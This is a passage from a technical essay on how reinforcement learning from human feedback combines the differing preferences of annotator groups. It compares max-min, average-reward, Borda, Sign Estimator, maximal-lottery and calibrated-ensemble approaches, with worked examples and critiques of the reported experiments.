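Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge the remaining problem. Even with a perfect reward for every group, they write, developers who want one model still have to decide how it should treat groups that disagree. Their answer is the max-min rule, the egalitarian rule in the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice. The policy should therefore maximize

$$\min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

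*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists the method among several that make the aggregation rule more explicit. The researchers chose this rule without input from the annotators.

Training is again a loop in which the developers sample responses from the current policy, score them with every group's reward model, and update the policy to raise the reward of the group with the lowest average, with the usual penalty for drift. If the policy starts by returning X, Y and Z equally often, the majority's expected reward is 6 and the minority's is 5.33. The first updates therefore raise the minority's reward by making X rarer. Once the majority's average falls below the minority's, the updates raise the majority's reward instead. With a weak drift penalty, the policy settles on Y, which gives both groups 6.

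### Tests on simulated groups

The smaller experiment used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to complete movie reviews. In the training data, 80% of the comparisons came from a simulated majority that preferred positive reviews, and 20% came from a minority that preferred short ones. A sentiment classifier and a length count supplied the labels. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two groups' preferences were different but not opposed.

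The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open chatbot model, and three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that an elementary school student could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The other pairs set concise answers against very informative ones, and friendly, funny answers against unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. With the number of groups set to two, the sorting procedure assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds.

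The researchers first showed how a single reward model fails as the groups become unequal, using the elementary school and PhD pair.

| Ratio of majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin flip would. Chakraborty and colleagues report that overall accuracy falls from 68.6% with balanced groups to 56.8% at 10:1, but they weight the two groups equally. Weighted by group size, accuracy at 10:1 is about 68.9%, slightly higher than with balanced groups, so a developer who tested the model on a random sample of that population would not notice the problem.

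They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won. In the unbalanced rows, the elementary school, concise and friendly groups were the majorities.

| Training | Elementary | PhD | Concise | Informative | Friendly | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
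| Max-min | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Max-min training wins about 57% of comparisons on average for the three minorities, compared with about 45% for a single reward trained on 10:1 data. But the researchers fitted the max-min reward models on evenly mixed groups, so this gap combines the effect of the max-min rule with the effect of more balanced data. Compared with the fairer baseline, a single reward trained on 1:1 data, max-min training gains 4.3 percentage points on average for the PhD, informative and unfriendly groups, and 1.4 points for their counterparts.

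With 50 prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by 14 points in either direction. Max-min training beats the 1:1 baseline for all six groups, which is mildly encouraging, but the six results aren't independent because they share prompts and trained policies. The experiment supports the claim that unbalanced data hurts minorities under a single reward. It can't show how much the max-min rule helps once the data are balanced, and it involved no human disagreement.

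### How many groups, and how large

The max-min rule ignores how many people are in each group. Suppose a third group, making up 1% of the population, values X, Y and Z at 3, 1 and 2, while the other two groups keep their relative sizes.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (about 74%) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Minority (about 25%) | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| New group (1%) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
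| Average reward | 5.23 | 5.95 | 6.21 |

The max-min choice moves from Y to Z, while the averages hardly change. The effect is larger if the policy can randomize, as a language model does. Without a drift penalty, the policy that does best for its worst-off group returns X 73% of the time and Z 27%. Compared with Y, this raises the new group's expected reward from 1 to 2.7 but lowers that of the original minority, a quarter of the population, from 6 to 2.7.

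An egalitarian can reply that the rule is working as intended. Under Y, the new group would get the lowest reward, and its small size doesn't make its members any better off. If protection depended on a group's size, developers could dismiss any complaint by showing that hardly anyone shares it. In the Pell Grant example, the reason to mention the grant is that a poorer student loses out without the information, and each student's loss is the same whether such students make up 20% of the customers or 2%.

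The reply is persuasive when the worst-off group stands to lose something serious. It is much less persuasive when the group just prefers unfriendly answers, and the two cases differ under the rule only in the size of the rewards. Some proposals therefore guarantee every group a minimum and use another rule for the rest. The reply also depends on an interpersonal comparison between the new group's reward of 1 and the other groups' 6.

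Even a committed egalitarian has to decide which groups count. The new group ranks X first, Z second and Y last, so it agrees with the majority on two of the three pairs and with the minority on one. If the developers fit two reward models, the sorting procedure will probably place the new group with the majority, where its 1% barely affects the fitted reward, and the policy will stay at Y. If they fit three and the procedure finds the new group, the policy will move away from Y. The number of models, which the developers choose before applying the max-min rule, can therefore decide the outcome.

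With a single group, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF, and with one group per person, any individual's low reward can steer the policy. With any number in between, each group's reward is still a Bradley–Terry fit to everyone in it, so disagreement inside a group is still aggregated by Borda count, as before. Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of groups to two because they had built their populations from two groups, while Chidambaram and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. But the number that best predicts people's choices may not protect the right people, since a separate model for 1% of annotators can improve overall accuracy only slightly.

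### Small groups have little data

The max-min rule doesn't weight groups by size, but it relies on reward estimates that are less accurate for smaller groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated the movie review experiment with minorities of different sizes. As the minority's share of the data shrank, max-min training served it worse, and the minority needed a share of roughly 20% to come close to parity with the majority. This is because the error in a group's fitted reward shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a group with 1% of the data has a margin of error about ten times that of the whole population. Training can then optimize the policy for a reward that doesn't match what the group wants.

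They address this by sharing part of the reward model across groups. One layer learns from everyone's comparisons which qualities matter, and a small set of weights for each group records how much that group cares about each quality. Unlike Chakraborty and colleagues, they assume that the developers already know who belongs to which group.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on movie reviews and school math problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority wanted mostly positive sentiment with some brevity. For the math problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority mainly wanted step-by-step explanations in a Socratic style. The table gives the minority's average score.

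| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared layer | Math, separate models | Math, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

On the reviews, a policy trained with the true rewards scored 0.808, and both methods fell short of that even at 20%. Sharing helped the smallest groups most, but on the math problems it did worse than separate models once the minority reached 15%. By then the minority had enough data to train its own model, and the shared layer may have pulled the minority's reward toward the majority's. The researchers also designed both tasks so that the groups had something in common, which is when sharing should help.

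### Cost, stability and the zero point

Max-min training also takes a lot of computation and is unstable, according to Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) in *MPO*, because it requires several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning on conflicting objectives. Their alternative, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), combines policies already trained separately for each group or objective, without further reinforcement learning.

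The derivation begins with the fact that the lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average. Maximizing the lowest reward is therefore a contest in which the policy tries to raise a weighted average and an opponent picks the weights $\lambda_k$ to lower it. Wang and colleagues show that the order of the two moves doesn't matter, so we can fix the weights first. The best policy for fixed weights is then the familiar exponential form, $\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta \sum_k \lambda_k r_k(y)}$. Each separate policy has the same form with its own reward, $\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r_k(y)}$, and the weights sum to 1, so

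$$\pi(y) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y)^{\lambda_k}$$

The developers only have to find the weights and multiply the existing policies' probabilities. The result also shows that max-min training maximizes a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with weights that come from the contest and do not depend on the groups' sizes.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen 2.5-7B with three objectives: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the starting model. With a weak drift penalty, the lowest of the three win rates was 46.3% for MPO and 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF. With a stronger penalty, it was 53.1% for MPO and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. Reward Soups, a simpler method that averages the parameters of the separate models equally, scored 44.8% and 50.0%. It therefore did at least as well as MaxMin-RLHF on the measure that max-min training is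 meant to improve.

MPO and MaxMin-RLHF differed in more than their rules in this comparison. MPO used policies trained directly on preference data, while MaxMin-RLHF used three existing reward models from other developers, and the researchers tried only two penalty settings because of the resources reinforcement learning requires. The objectives were also qualities of an answer rather than groups of people. MPO has drawbacks too, since it keeps every separate policy in memory and has to recompute the weights whenever someone adds an objective.

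MPO also changes what counts as being worst off. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a group's rewards, but the max-min rule depends on it. In the original three-response example, adding 10 to all the majority's rewards makes the minority the lowest group for every response, and the choice moves from Y to Z. Subtracting 10 moves it to X. (Anyone who requires the choice to survive such shifts has to reject this form of max-min.) Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from each group's rewards before comparing them:

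$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r_k(y)}\big]$$

This constant is the highest score, after the drift penalty, that a policy trained for group $k$ alone could reach. Subtracting it makes the rule minimize the largest alignment gap instead of maximizing the lowest reward. Chidambaram and colleagues explicitly adopt a similar standard called min-max regret, where a group's regret is the reward it loses by not having its own policy.

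The two standards can select different responses. Suppose we ignore the drift penalty and choose a single response. X leaves the minority 10 points below its favorite, Y leaves it 4 points below, and Z leaves the majority 2 points below. Minimizing the largest regret selects Z, while maximizing the lowest reward selects Y. Both rules protect the worst-off group, but the first compares each group's reward with the highest it could have had, and the second compares it with the other groups' rewards.

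## The argument for maximizing average reward

The max-min rule depends on where zero lies on each group's reward scale, which comparisons don't reveal. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use this weakness to argue for the average rule. They model a population as several types of user, each with its own reward. But they want one policy for everyone, either because a chatbot can't tell which type of user is asking or because some matters, such as truth and safety, may call for a shared standard. Developers then have to combine the types' rewards, and the researchers argue that a weighted sum is the only sound way to do it.

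### Rules that survive a change of zero

Even if developers know exactly how often each type prefers each response to every other, many sets of rewards fit those preferences, because the zero point of each type's rewards is arbitrary. Shirali and colleagues require a rule to rank the responses the same way under every set of rewards that fits. Otherwise, two teams with identical data could train for different goals because their software returned different sets of rewards.

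In the three-response example, we can subtract 3 from all the minority's rewards, so that X, Y and Z are worth −3, 3 and 7 to its members. The table compares three rules before and after this change. One is Nash welfare, which multiplies everyone's rewards together, here those of three majority members and one minority member. Like max-min, it favors even outcomes. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but the first response has higher Nash welfare.

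| | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reward, original | 0 | 6 | 5 | Y |
| Lowest reward, after subtracting 3 | −3 | 3 | 5 | Z |
| Product of rewards, original | 0 | 1,296 | 1,250 | Y |
| Product of rewards, after subtracting 3 | −1,029 | 648 | 875 | Z |
| Average reward, original | 5.25 | 6.00 | 6.25 | Z |
| Average reward, after subtracting 3 | 4.50 | 5.25 | 5.50 | Z |

Max-min and Nash welfare both switch from Y to Z, although nobody's preferences have changed. Every average falls by 0.75, so the ranking by average reward stays the same.

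The general proof works with a rule $f$ that takes the list $r$ of all types' rewards for one response and returns a single score. If the constants $c$ added to the types' rewards must make no difference, then the gap between two responses' scores can depend only on the gap between their rewards:

$$f(r_2 + c) - f(r_1 + c) = \psi(r_2 - r_1)$$

Setting $c = -r_1$ shows that $\psi(r) = f(r) - f(0)$, and substituting this back gives $\psi(r + \Delta) = \psi(r) + \psi(\Delta)$. The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums, so

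$$f(r) = f(0) + \sum_u w_u r_u$$

The first step is slightly too strong, since the requirement concerns only the order of the responses. The cube of a weighted sum would also meet the requirement, but it gives the same order as the sum itself, so the conclusion about rankings still holds.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights $w_u$, so even a rule that puts all the weight on one type passes the test. Shirali and colleagues weight people equally because, they write, unequal weights would need a strong justification. Most people would probably agree, but this is a moral premise that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

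The theorem also covers only rules that score a response using that response's rewards alone. As the researchers acknowledge in a footnote, Borda count also meets the requirement, because it depends on the gaps between a response and its rivals. So does min-max regret, for much the same reason. A defender of max-min can likewise avoid the theorem by measuring everyone's rewards from some reference point before comparing them.

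One possible anchor is a baseline response, such as a polite refusal, whose reward is set to zero for everyone. Max-min then becomes very conservative. Any response that leaves someone worse off than the baseline has a lowest reward below zero, so the baseline wins unless another response is better for everybody. In the example, whichever of X, Y and Z serves as the baseline wins. Using this anchor also requires assuming that the baseline leaves everyone equally well off, which is doubtful if one person urgently needs the information and another is just curious.

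Developers could instead give each person's worst response a 0 and their best a 1. Max-min then picks Y, which is worth 0.5 to the majority and 0.6 to the minority. This rescaling assumes the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone, so a person with mild preferences counts as much as one with a lot at stake. It also lets irrelevant responses affect the choice. Suppose we add a terrible fourth response, worth −13 to the majority and 0 to the minority. On the new scale the majority values X, Y and Z at 1, 0.95 and 0.9, and max-min switches to Z.

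### A common scale for different people

Averaging rewards across people requires a common scale, though not a common zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values Z at 10 and Y at 6 picks Z 98% of the time. Suppose the minority's members pick Z only 83% of the time. They may care less about the difference, or they may care just as much but read the responses in a hurry. Both explanations produce the same choices, and so the same fitted gap of 1.6 instead of 4.

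Multiplying all the minority's rewards by 0.4 gives 0, 2.4 and 4. The averages for X, Y and Z are then 5.25, 5.10 and 4.75, so the average rule selects X instead of Z. However, the minority still ranks the responses in the same order, with Z first and X last.

Shirali and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the same formula, with the same amount of noise, turns everyone's rewards into choices. If we drop that assumption and also require the ranking to stay the same when any person's rewards are rescaled, the average fails a test like the one max-min failed. When two people disagree about which of two responses is better, multiplying one person's rewards by a large enough number makes the average favor that person's preference. A weighted sum passes only if it gives all the weight to one person. Max-min therefore requires comparing levels of reward between people, and the average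 requires comparing the sizes of the gaps between their rewards.

Economists often defend the average with a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, and *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites it to justify using the average. The theorem concerns lotteries, and it suits language models because a policy is a lottery over responses. It assumes that each person and society as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant.

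Like the theorem of Shirali and colleagues, this theorem doesn't determine the weights. Expected utility theory lets us multiply anyone's utility by any positive number if we divide that person's weight by the same number, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of utility. The economist Peter Diamond disputed the assumption that society maximizes expected utility. He argued in 1967 that if two people have equal claims to something only one can have, society may reasonably prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either of them outright. A society that maximizes expected utility can't have that preference.

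*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) describes the choice of units more generally. It treats people's utilities as comparable when a common unit can express them all, and finds that the most widely studied ways of aggregating expected-utility preferences all add up utilities, differing only in the unit each implicitly uses. On this account, a developer who decides to maximize "the average" still has to choose a unit.

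The method in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) learns how much weight each stakeholder gives to several criteria, scales each person's list of weights to unit length, and averages the lists. The paper says that this step "requires fixing a common normalization" and mentions making each person's weights sum to 1 as an alternative. Scaling to unit length gives more influence to people with broad concerns. Someone who cares about a single criterion contributes a total weight of 1 either way, but someone who cares equally about two contributes 1.41 with unit-length scaling instead of 1.

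Shirali and colleagues concede that choosing an aggregation rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people extra weight. In their experiments, they chose the rule themselves.

### Where Borda and the average differ

Maximizing average reward has an advantage over ordinary RLHF because it accounts for how strongly people feel. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, everyone values the first of two responses at 0.5. For the second, 90% of people assign a value of 1, but the other 10% find it offensive and assign −10. Borda count picks the second response, while maximizing the average picks the first.

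Maximizing the average doesn't always lead to the gentler outcome, though. In another example, a third of users want long summaries (worth 4 to them, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third want short ones just as strongly, and a third slightly prefer medium. Borda count selects medium. Maximizing the average selects long or short, although each is worth nothing to two thirds of users. The researchers call Borda's choice "mediocrity promotion", but someone who isn't committed to maximizing the average might call it a fair compromise.

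For a case with real data, they used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They sorted respondents into three types by political leaning: Republican (45%), Democratic (48%) and neither (7%). They estimated a reward for every option from each type's answers, then ranked the options by both rules.

Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each type ranked it only second or third. The average put "not at all likely" first, which Republicans ranked first and the unaligned ranked second. Borda count's top answer also changed when the researchers shifted a fifth of the probability of appearing in the comparisons from some options to others. The average doesn't depend on how often each option appears.

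This was a selected example, and the two rankings agreed on most of the survey questions, probably because the types often gave similar answers. Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing the comparison frequencies could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136.

The rewards rest on the researchers' questionable assumption that the share of a type choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of that option's reward. If 40% of a party choose one answer and 10% another, this assumption gives the whole party a reward gap of about 1.4 between the two. The average therefore treats a split within the party as a moderate preference shared by all its members.

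### Learning the average from choices

Even if we grant a common scale, developers can't estimate the average reward from anonymous comparisons. In an example adapted from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of people prefer A to B by 1, and the other 30% prefer B to A by 4. The average favors B by 0.5, but A wins 51.7% of comparisons, the same share as if everyone preferred A by about 0.07.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this impossibility for people who always pick the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any choice model in which probabilities vary continuously with rewards. In one proof, they dilute a population by making it 1% of a larger one whose other members are indifferent between all responses, then multiply the original members' rewards by 100. This leaves every average reward unchanged, but the original members can now move a win rate by at most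 half a percentage point from 50%. With more dilution, the data become almost indistinguishable from coin flips. Since this works for any starting population, such data are compatible with every possible ranking by average reward, and no method that uses a limited amount of data can beat guessing in every case.

Developers can do better if they know which labels came from the same person. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap between two responses for a random person and $\bar\Delta$ its average. A standard approximation for the pooled win rate is

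$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Ordinary training keeps only the first term. The second corrects for disagreement, but it requires the variance of the gap, and Shirali and colleagues prove that the usual kinds of estimator can't recover that from anonymous data either. So they have the same person judge two comparisons and train a model to predict both answers together. The model can then estimate how often someone would pick A on two independent occasions. If everyone is undecided, the answer is 25%. If half the population picks A 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it is 41%. A's overall win rate is 50% in both cases, so the excess over 25% measures disagreement.

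In the example with A and B, the true average gap is −0.5. At that gap, the uncorrected formula predicts that A wins 38% of the time. The corrected formula predicts 53% if it has the true variance of 5.25, which is close to the actual 51.7%. But the researchers' method of estimating the variance from paired labels would return only about 1.9, because the logistic function flattens large gaps, and the corrected prediction would then be 43%. This underestimate may help explain why the correction worked better in their simulations when they made it stronger than the theory suggested. In those simulations, which had 40 possible responses and three types of user, ordinary training favored the responses in the middle, while the corrected version favored the two with the highest average reward.

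A more demanding approach is to have every type label every pair. Shirali and colleagues found a loss function that uses such labels to train a policy toward the correct average, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. It works because people sometimes choose against their usual preference, and they do so less often when they feel strongly. Suppose two equally large types have reward gaps (A minus B) of 1 and −4. Both pick A 1.3% of the time, and both pick B 26.4% of the time. When they agree, then, they pick B 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that rate for a gap of −3, which is the sum of the two types' gaps. Dividing by two gives the average gap of −1.5.

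The method discards the other 72% of the labels, and the discarded share grows quickly with the number of types. With ten types that are all undecided, only one comparison in 512 is unanimous. The researchers prove that, with more than three types, no loss function of this kind can use the non-unanimous comparisons and still reach the right policy. Developers who train the policy directly must therefore choose between a method that converges on the right policy (consistency) and one that uses all the data (sample efficiency).

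They tested the unanimous-only loss by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations respectively. An ordinary reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained with the new loss agreed on 93.9%. For policies trained directly, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. But for the training data, the researchers drew labels for each pair repeatedly until all three types agreed. The new method therefore used many more labels than the ordinary one, and the experiment doesn't show which is better with the same number of labels.

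As a practical alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, and using the averages to relabel the data. This method is consistent and uses all the labels, but developers have to train and store a model for every type. The max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues also begins by fitting a reward for each group, so maximizing the average this way would need much the same information about people as max-min, and the two would differ only in the last step.

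### Assuming symmetry

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average from anonymous choices by adding an assumption about how people differ. They start by working out how ordinary RLHF weights people when the differences between responses follow a normal distribution. Each person's preferences get a weight proportional to $p(1-p)$, averaged over comparisons, where $p$ is that person's chance of picking the first response. This average is 0.25 for someone who is always undecided and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure of every choice.

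Under the researchers' assumptions, RLHF weights a person's preferences in inverse proportion to their strength, so the person's total influence levels off instead of vanishing. Beyond a certain point, caring ten times as much adds almost nothing. The researchers therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that RLHF ends up ignoring the people who care most.

Their remedy, the Sign Estimator, assumes that people's rewards are distributed symmetrically around the average. If two responses have the same average reward, people who favor the first by some amount balance people who favor the second by the same amount, and each response wins half the time. Raising one response's average pushes its win rate above half. The majority's choice on every pair therefore matches the ranking by average reward. To find that ranking, the estimator minimizes the number of comparisons the reward model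 gets wrong, regardless of by how much. In practice, the researchers replace this count with a smooth approximation that a computer can optimize.

They tested the method on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each one, using a real person's answers to a long survey, and judged pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a vector of preferences to each simulated person and treated the average vector as the true one. The angle between the estimate and the true average fell from 63 degrees with ordinary RLHF to 41 degrees with the Sign Estimator, and the share of pairs ranked differently from the true average fell from 12% to 8%. The Sign Estimator also beat the grouping procedure of Chakraborty and colleagues, which requires knowing who made each choice. The simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric, so the method can tolerate some departure from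 its assumption of symmetry.

The symmetry assumption fails when a small group has intense preferences on one side. In the three-response example, the majority prefers X to both other responses, so the Sign Estimator picks X, while the average rule picks Z. In the example with A and B, the Sign Estimator picks A, which has the lower average. Where symmetry holds, majority rule and the average always agree, so the assumption excludes the cases in which a developer's choice of the average would change the result.

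### Worst-case losses and maximal lotteries

If developers can't reliably find the response with the highest average utility, they can still limit how far below it they fall. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this shortfall with distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any output could achieve, divided by the average utility of the output a rule selects, in the worst possible population. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half the best possible average.

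The ratio depends on the zero point, so they need an anchor too, and they assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that everyone chooses with the same consistency $\kappa$, so a person who values two responses at $u$ and $v$ picks the first with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u - v))$. (The paper calls this parameter $\beta$.)

If each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

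$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

The proof uses an example in which a few people strongly prefer one response. Suppose $\kappa = 5$ and 2.5% of people assign this special response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else assigns it 0 and the others 0.01. The majority's weak preferences against the special response cancel the minority's strong preferences for it, so every response wins half its comparisons. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but it can't be identified from the comparison data.

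Collecting several comparisons from each person could reveal the special response, but it wouldn't help with most standard voting rules, because they don't select an option that loses to every other option head to head. A slight change to the numbers makes the special response such an option, and the same bound applies.

Maximal lotteries achieve the best possible guarantee. A maximal lottery is a random choice among responses, with probabilities set so that if we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, people prefer the first at least half the time. When one response beats every other head to head, the lottery always returns it. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins, it returns each a third of the time. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the result, whereas it can with Borda count.

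The proof of the guarantee is short. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens as gaps grow, so for any utilities between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\kappa(u - v)) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \kappa\,(L u - \ell v), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa) - \frac{1}{2}}{\kappa}$$

Let $u$ be a person's utility for a response drawn from the maximal lottery, and $v$ their utility for a response drawn from the lottery with the highest average utility. No lottery beats a maximal one, so the left side is at least zero when averaged over people and draws. Therefore $L$ times the maximal lottery's average utility is at least $\ell$ times the best possible average, and the distortion is at most $L/\ell$, which equals $D(\kappa)$.

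For Borda count, Gölz and colleagues need to use the inequality twice, so their upper bound is $D(\kappa)^2$.

| Consistency $\kappa$ | Best possible guarantee, achieved by maximal lotteries | Upper bound for Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's true worst case may be better than this upper bound, but for large $\kappa$ it is at least about $\kappa$, roughly twice the figure for maximal lotteries. Both guarantees weaken as people choose more consistently, because a person who always picks their favorite doesn't reveal how strongly they prefer it.

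The usual limit on drift from the starting model makes the difference much larger. Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea of a maximal lottery to whole policies. It trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy within the same drift limit, usually by having it compete with versions of itself. Its distortion guarantee remains $D(\kappa)$, while the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. In the proof of the RLHF result, almost all the comparisons involve a response that the starting model hardly ever produces. The fitted rewards describe that response well but rank two others in the wrong order, and the drift limit forces the policy to choose between those two.

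These guarantees cover the worst case, so a maximal lottery may not return the best response for a given population. In the three-response example, it always returns X, which beats each of the other two responses head to head but has the lowest average reward.

A good average for the whole population can also hide losses in particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap, by letting the policy use different lotteries for different people. With enough data, each group's distortion is at most $D(\kappa)$, measured against the best single lottery for that group.

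They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. They treated the rescaled ratings as comparable utilities and chose six groups, such as people who work from home, partly by looking at a reserved sample of the data. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their method. Picking a coffee at random gave a distortion of 1.12, better than Nash learning, which raised the population's average at the expense of several groups. Their method did better than both by serving different mixes of coffee to different groups, which isn't possible when everyone has to share one output.

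## An ensemble that matches how people split

Max-min training learns a complete reward function for each group, which requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person. Developers often don't keep that record. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to learn several complete reward functions without it. They fit a mixture of reward models, which they call an ensemble, to the share of annotators who preferred each response in a pair. They also distrust fixed groups, because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and the same person can want different things in different contexts.

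### Matching the shares

Suppose the ensemble contains $k$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_k$, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that sum to 1. Each function votes for the response it scores higher, so the share of the ensemble that prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\hat P(y \succ y') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(y')\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If $P(y \succ y')$ is the true share of people, the ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated when

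$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat P(y \succ y') - P(y \succ y')\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

The average runs over prompts and pairs of responses drawn from the starting model. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means the ensemble's shares are typically off by about 10 percentage points.

In the three-response example, two functions are enough to get an error of zero. One has a weight of 0.75 and ranks X first, Y second and Z third. The other has a weight of 0.25 and ranks them in reverse. Only the order of the scores matters here, so the ensemble lacks the common scale that the average and max-min rules need.

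### How many reward functions it takes

An ensemble with one function per annotator would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be enormous, and nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. For a single prompt with $m$ responses, $m(m-1)/2 + 1$ functions (46 for ten responses) are always enough for perfect calibration. But Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find them, even when given every share exactly.

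Some sets of shares can't come from any population. Suppose 70% of people prefer X to Y, 70% prefer Y to Z and 70% prefer Z to X. One person's ranking can agree with at most two of these preferences, so the three shares can total at most 200%, but these total 210%. With many responses, such contradictions become very hard to detect. An algorithm that always found a calibrated ensemble when one existed could also order the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible run backward, a classic problem with no known fast solution.

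Approximate calibration needs surprisingly few functions. Pick $k$ people at random and give their reward functions equal weight. On a pair where the true share is $P$, the expected squared error of this ensemble is

$$\frac{P(1-P)}{k} \le \frac{1}{4k}$$

The average over all pairs obeys the same bound, so at least one choice of $k$ people must meet it. An error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires at most $\lceil 1/(4\varepsilon) \rceil$ functions, regardless of the number of people, prompts and responses. With 25 functions the typical error is at most 10 percentage points, and with 100 it is at most 5. But the proof only shows that a good small ensemble exists, and that ensemble consists of people's true reward functions, which developers don't have.

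Halpern and colleagues also prefer small ensembles because they worry that tailoring a model to every individual would reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers. They see a handful of policies as a middle way.

### Training one model at a time

In practice, the researchers add reward models one by one. They train the first to match the annotators' shares, and not a majority label, by minimizing the squared difference between the share and the model's predicted probability. They then compute the remaining error on each pair, $e = P - \hat P$, and train the next model to minimize

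$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(e - \sigma(r_j(y) - r_j(y'))\big)^2\Big]$$

After each addition they refit all the weights, leaving the earlier models unchanged.

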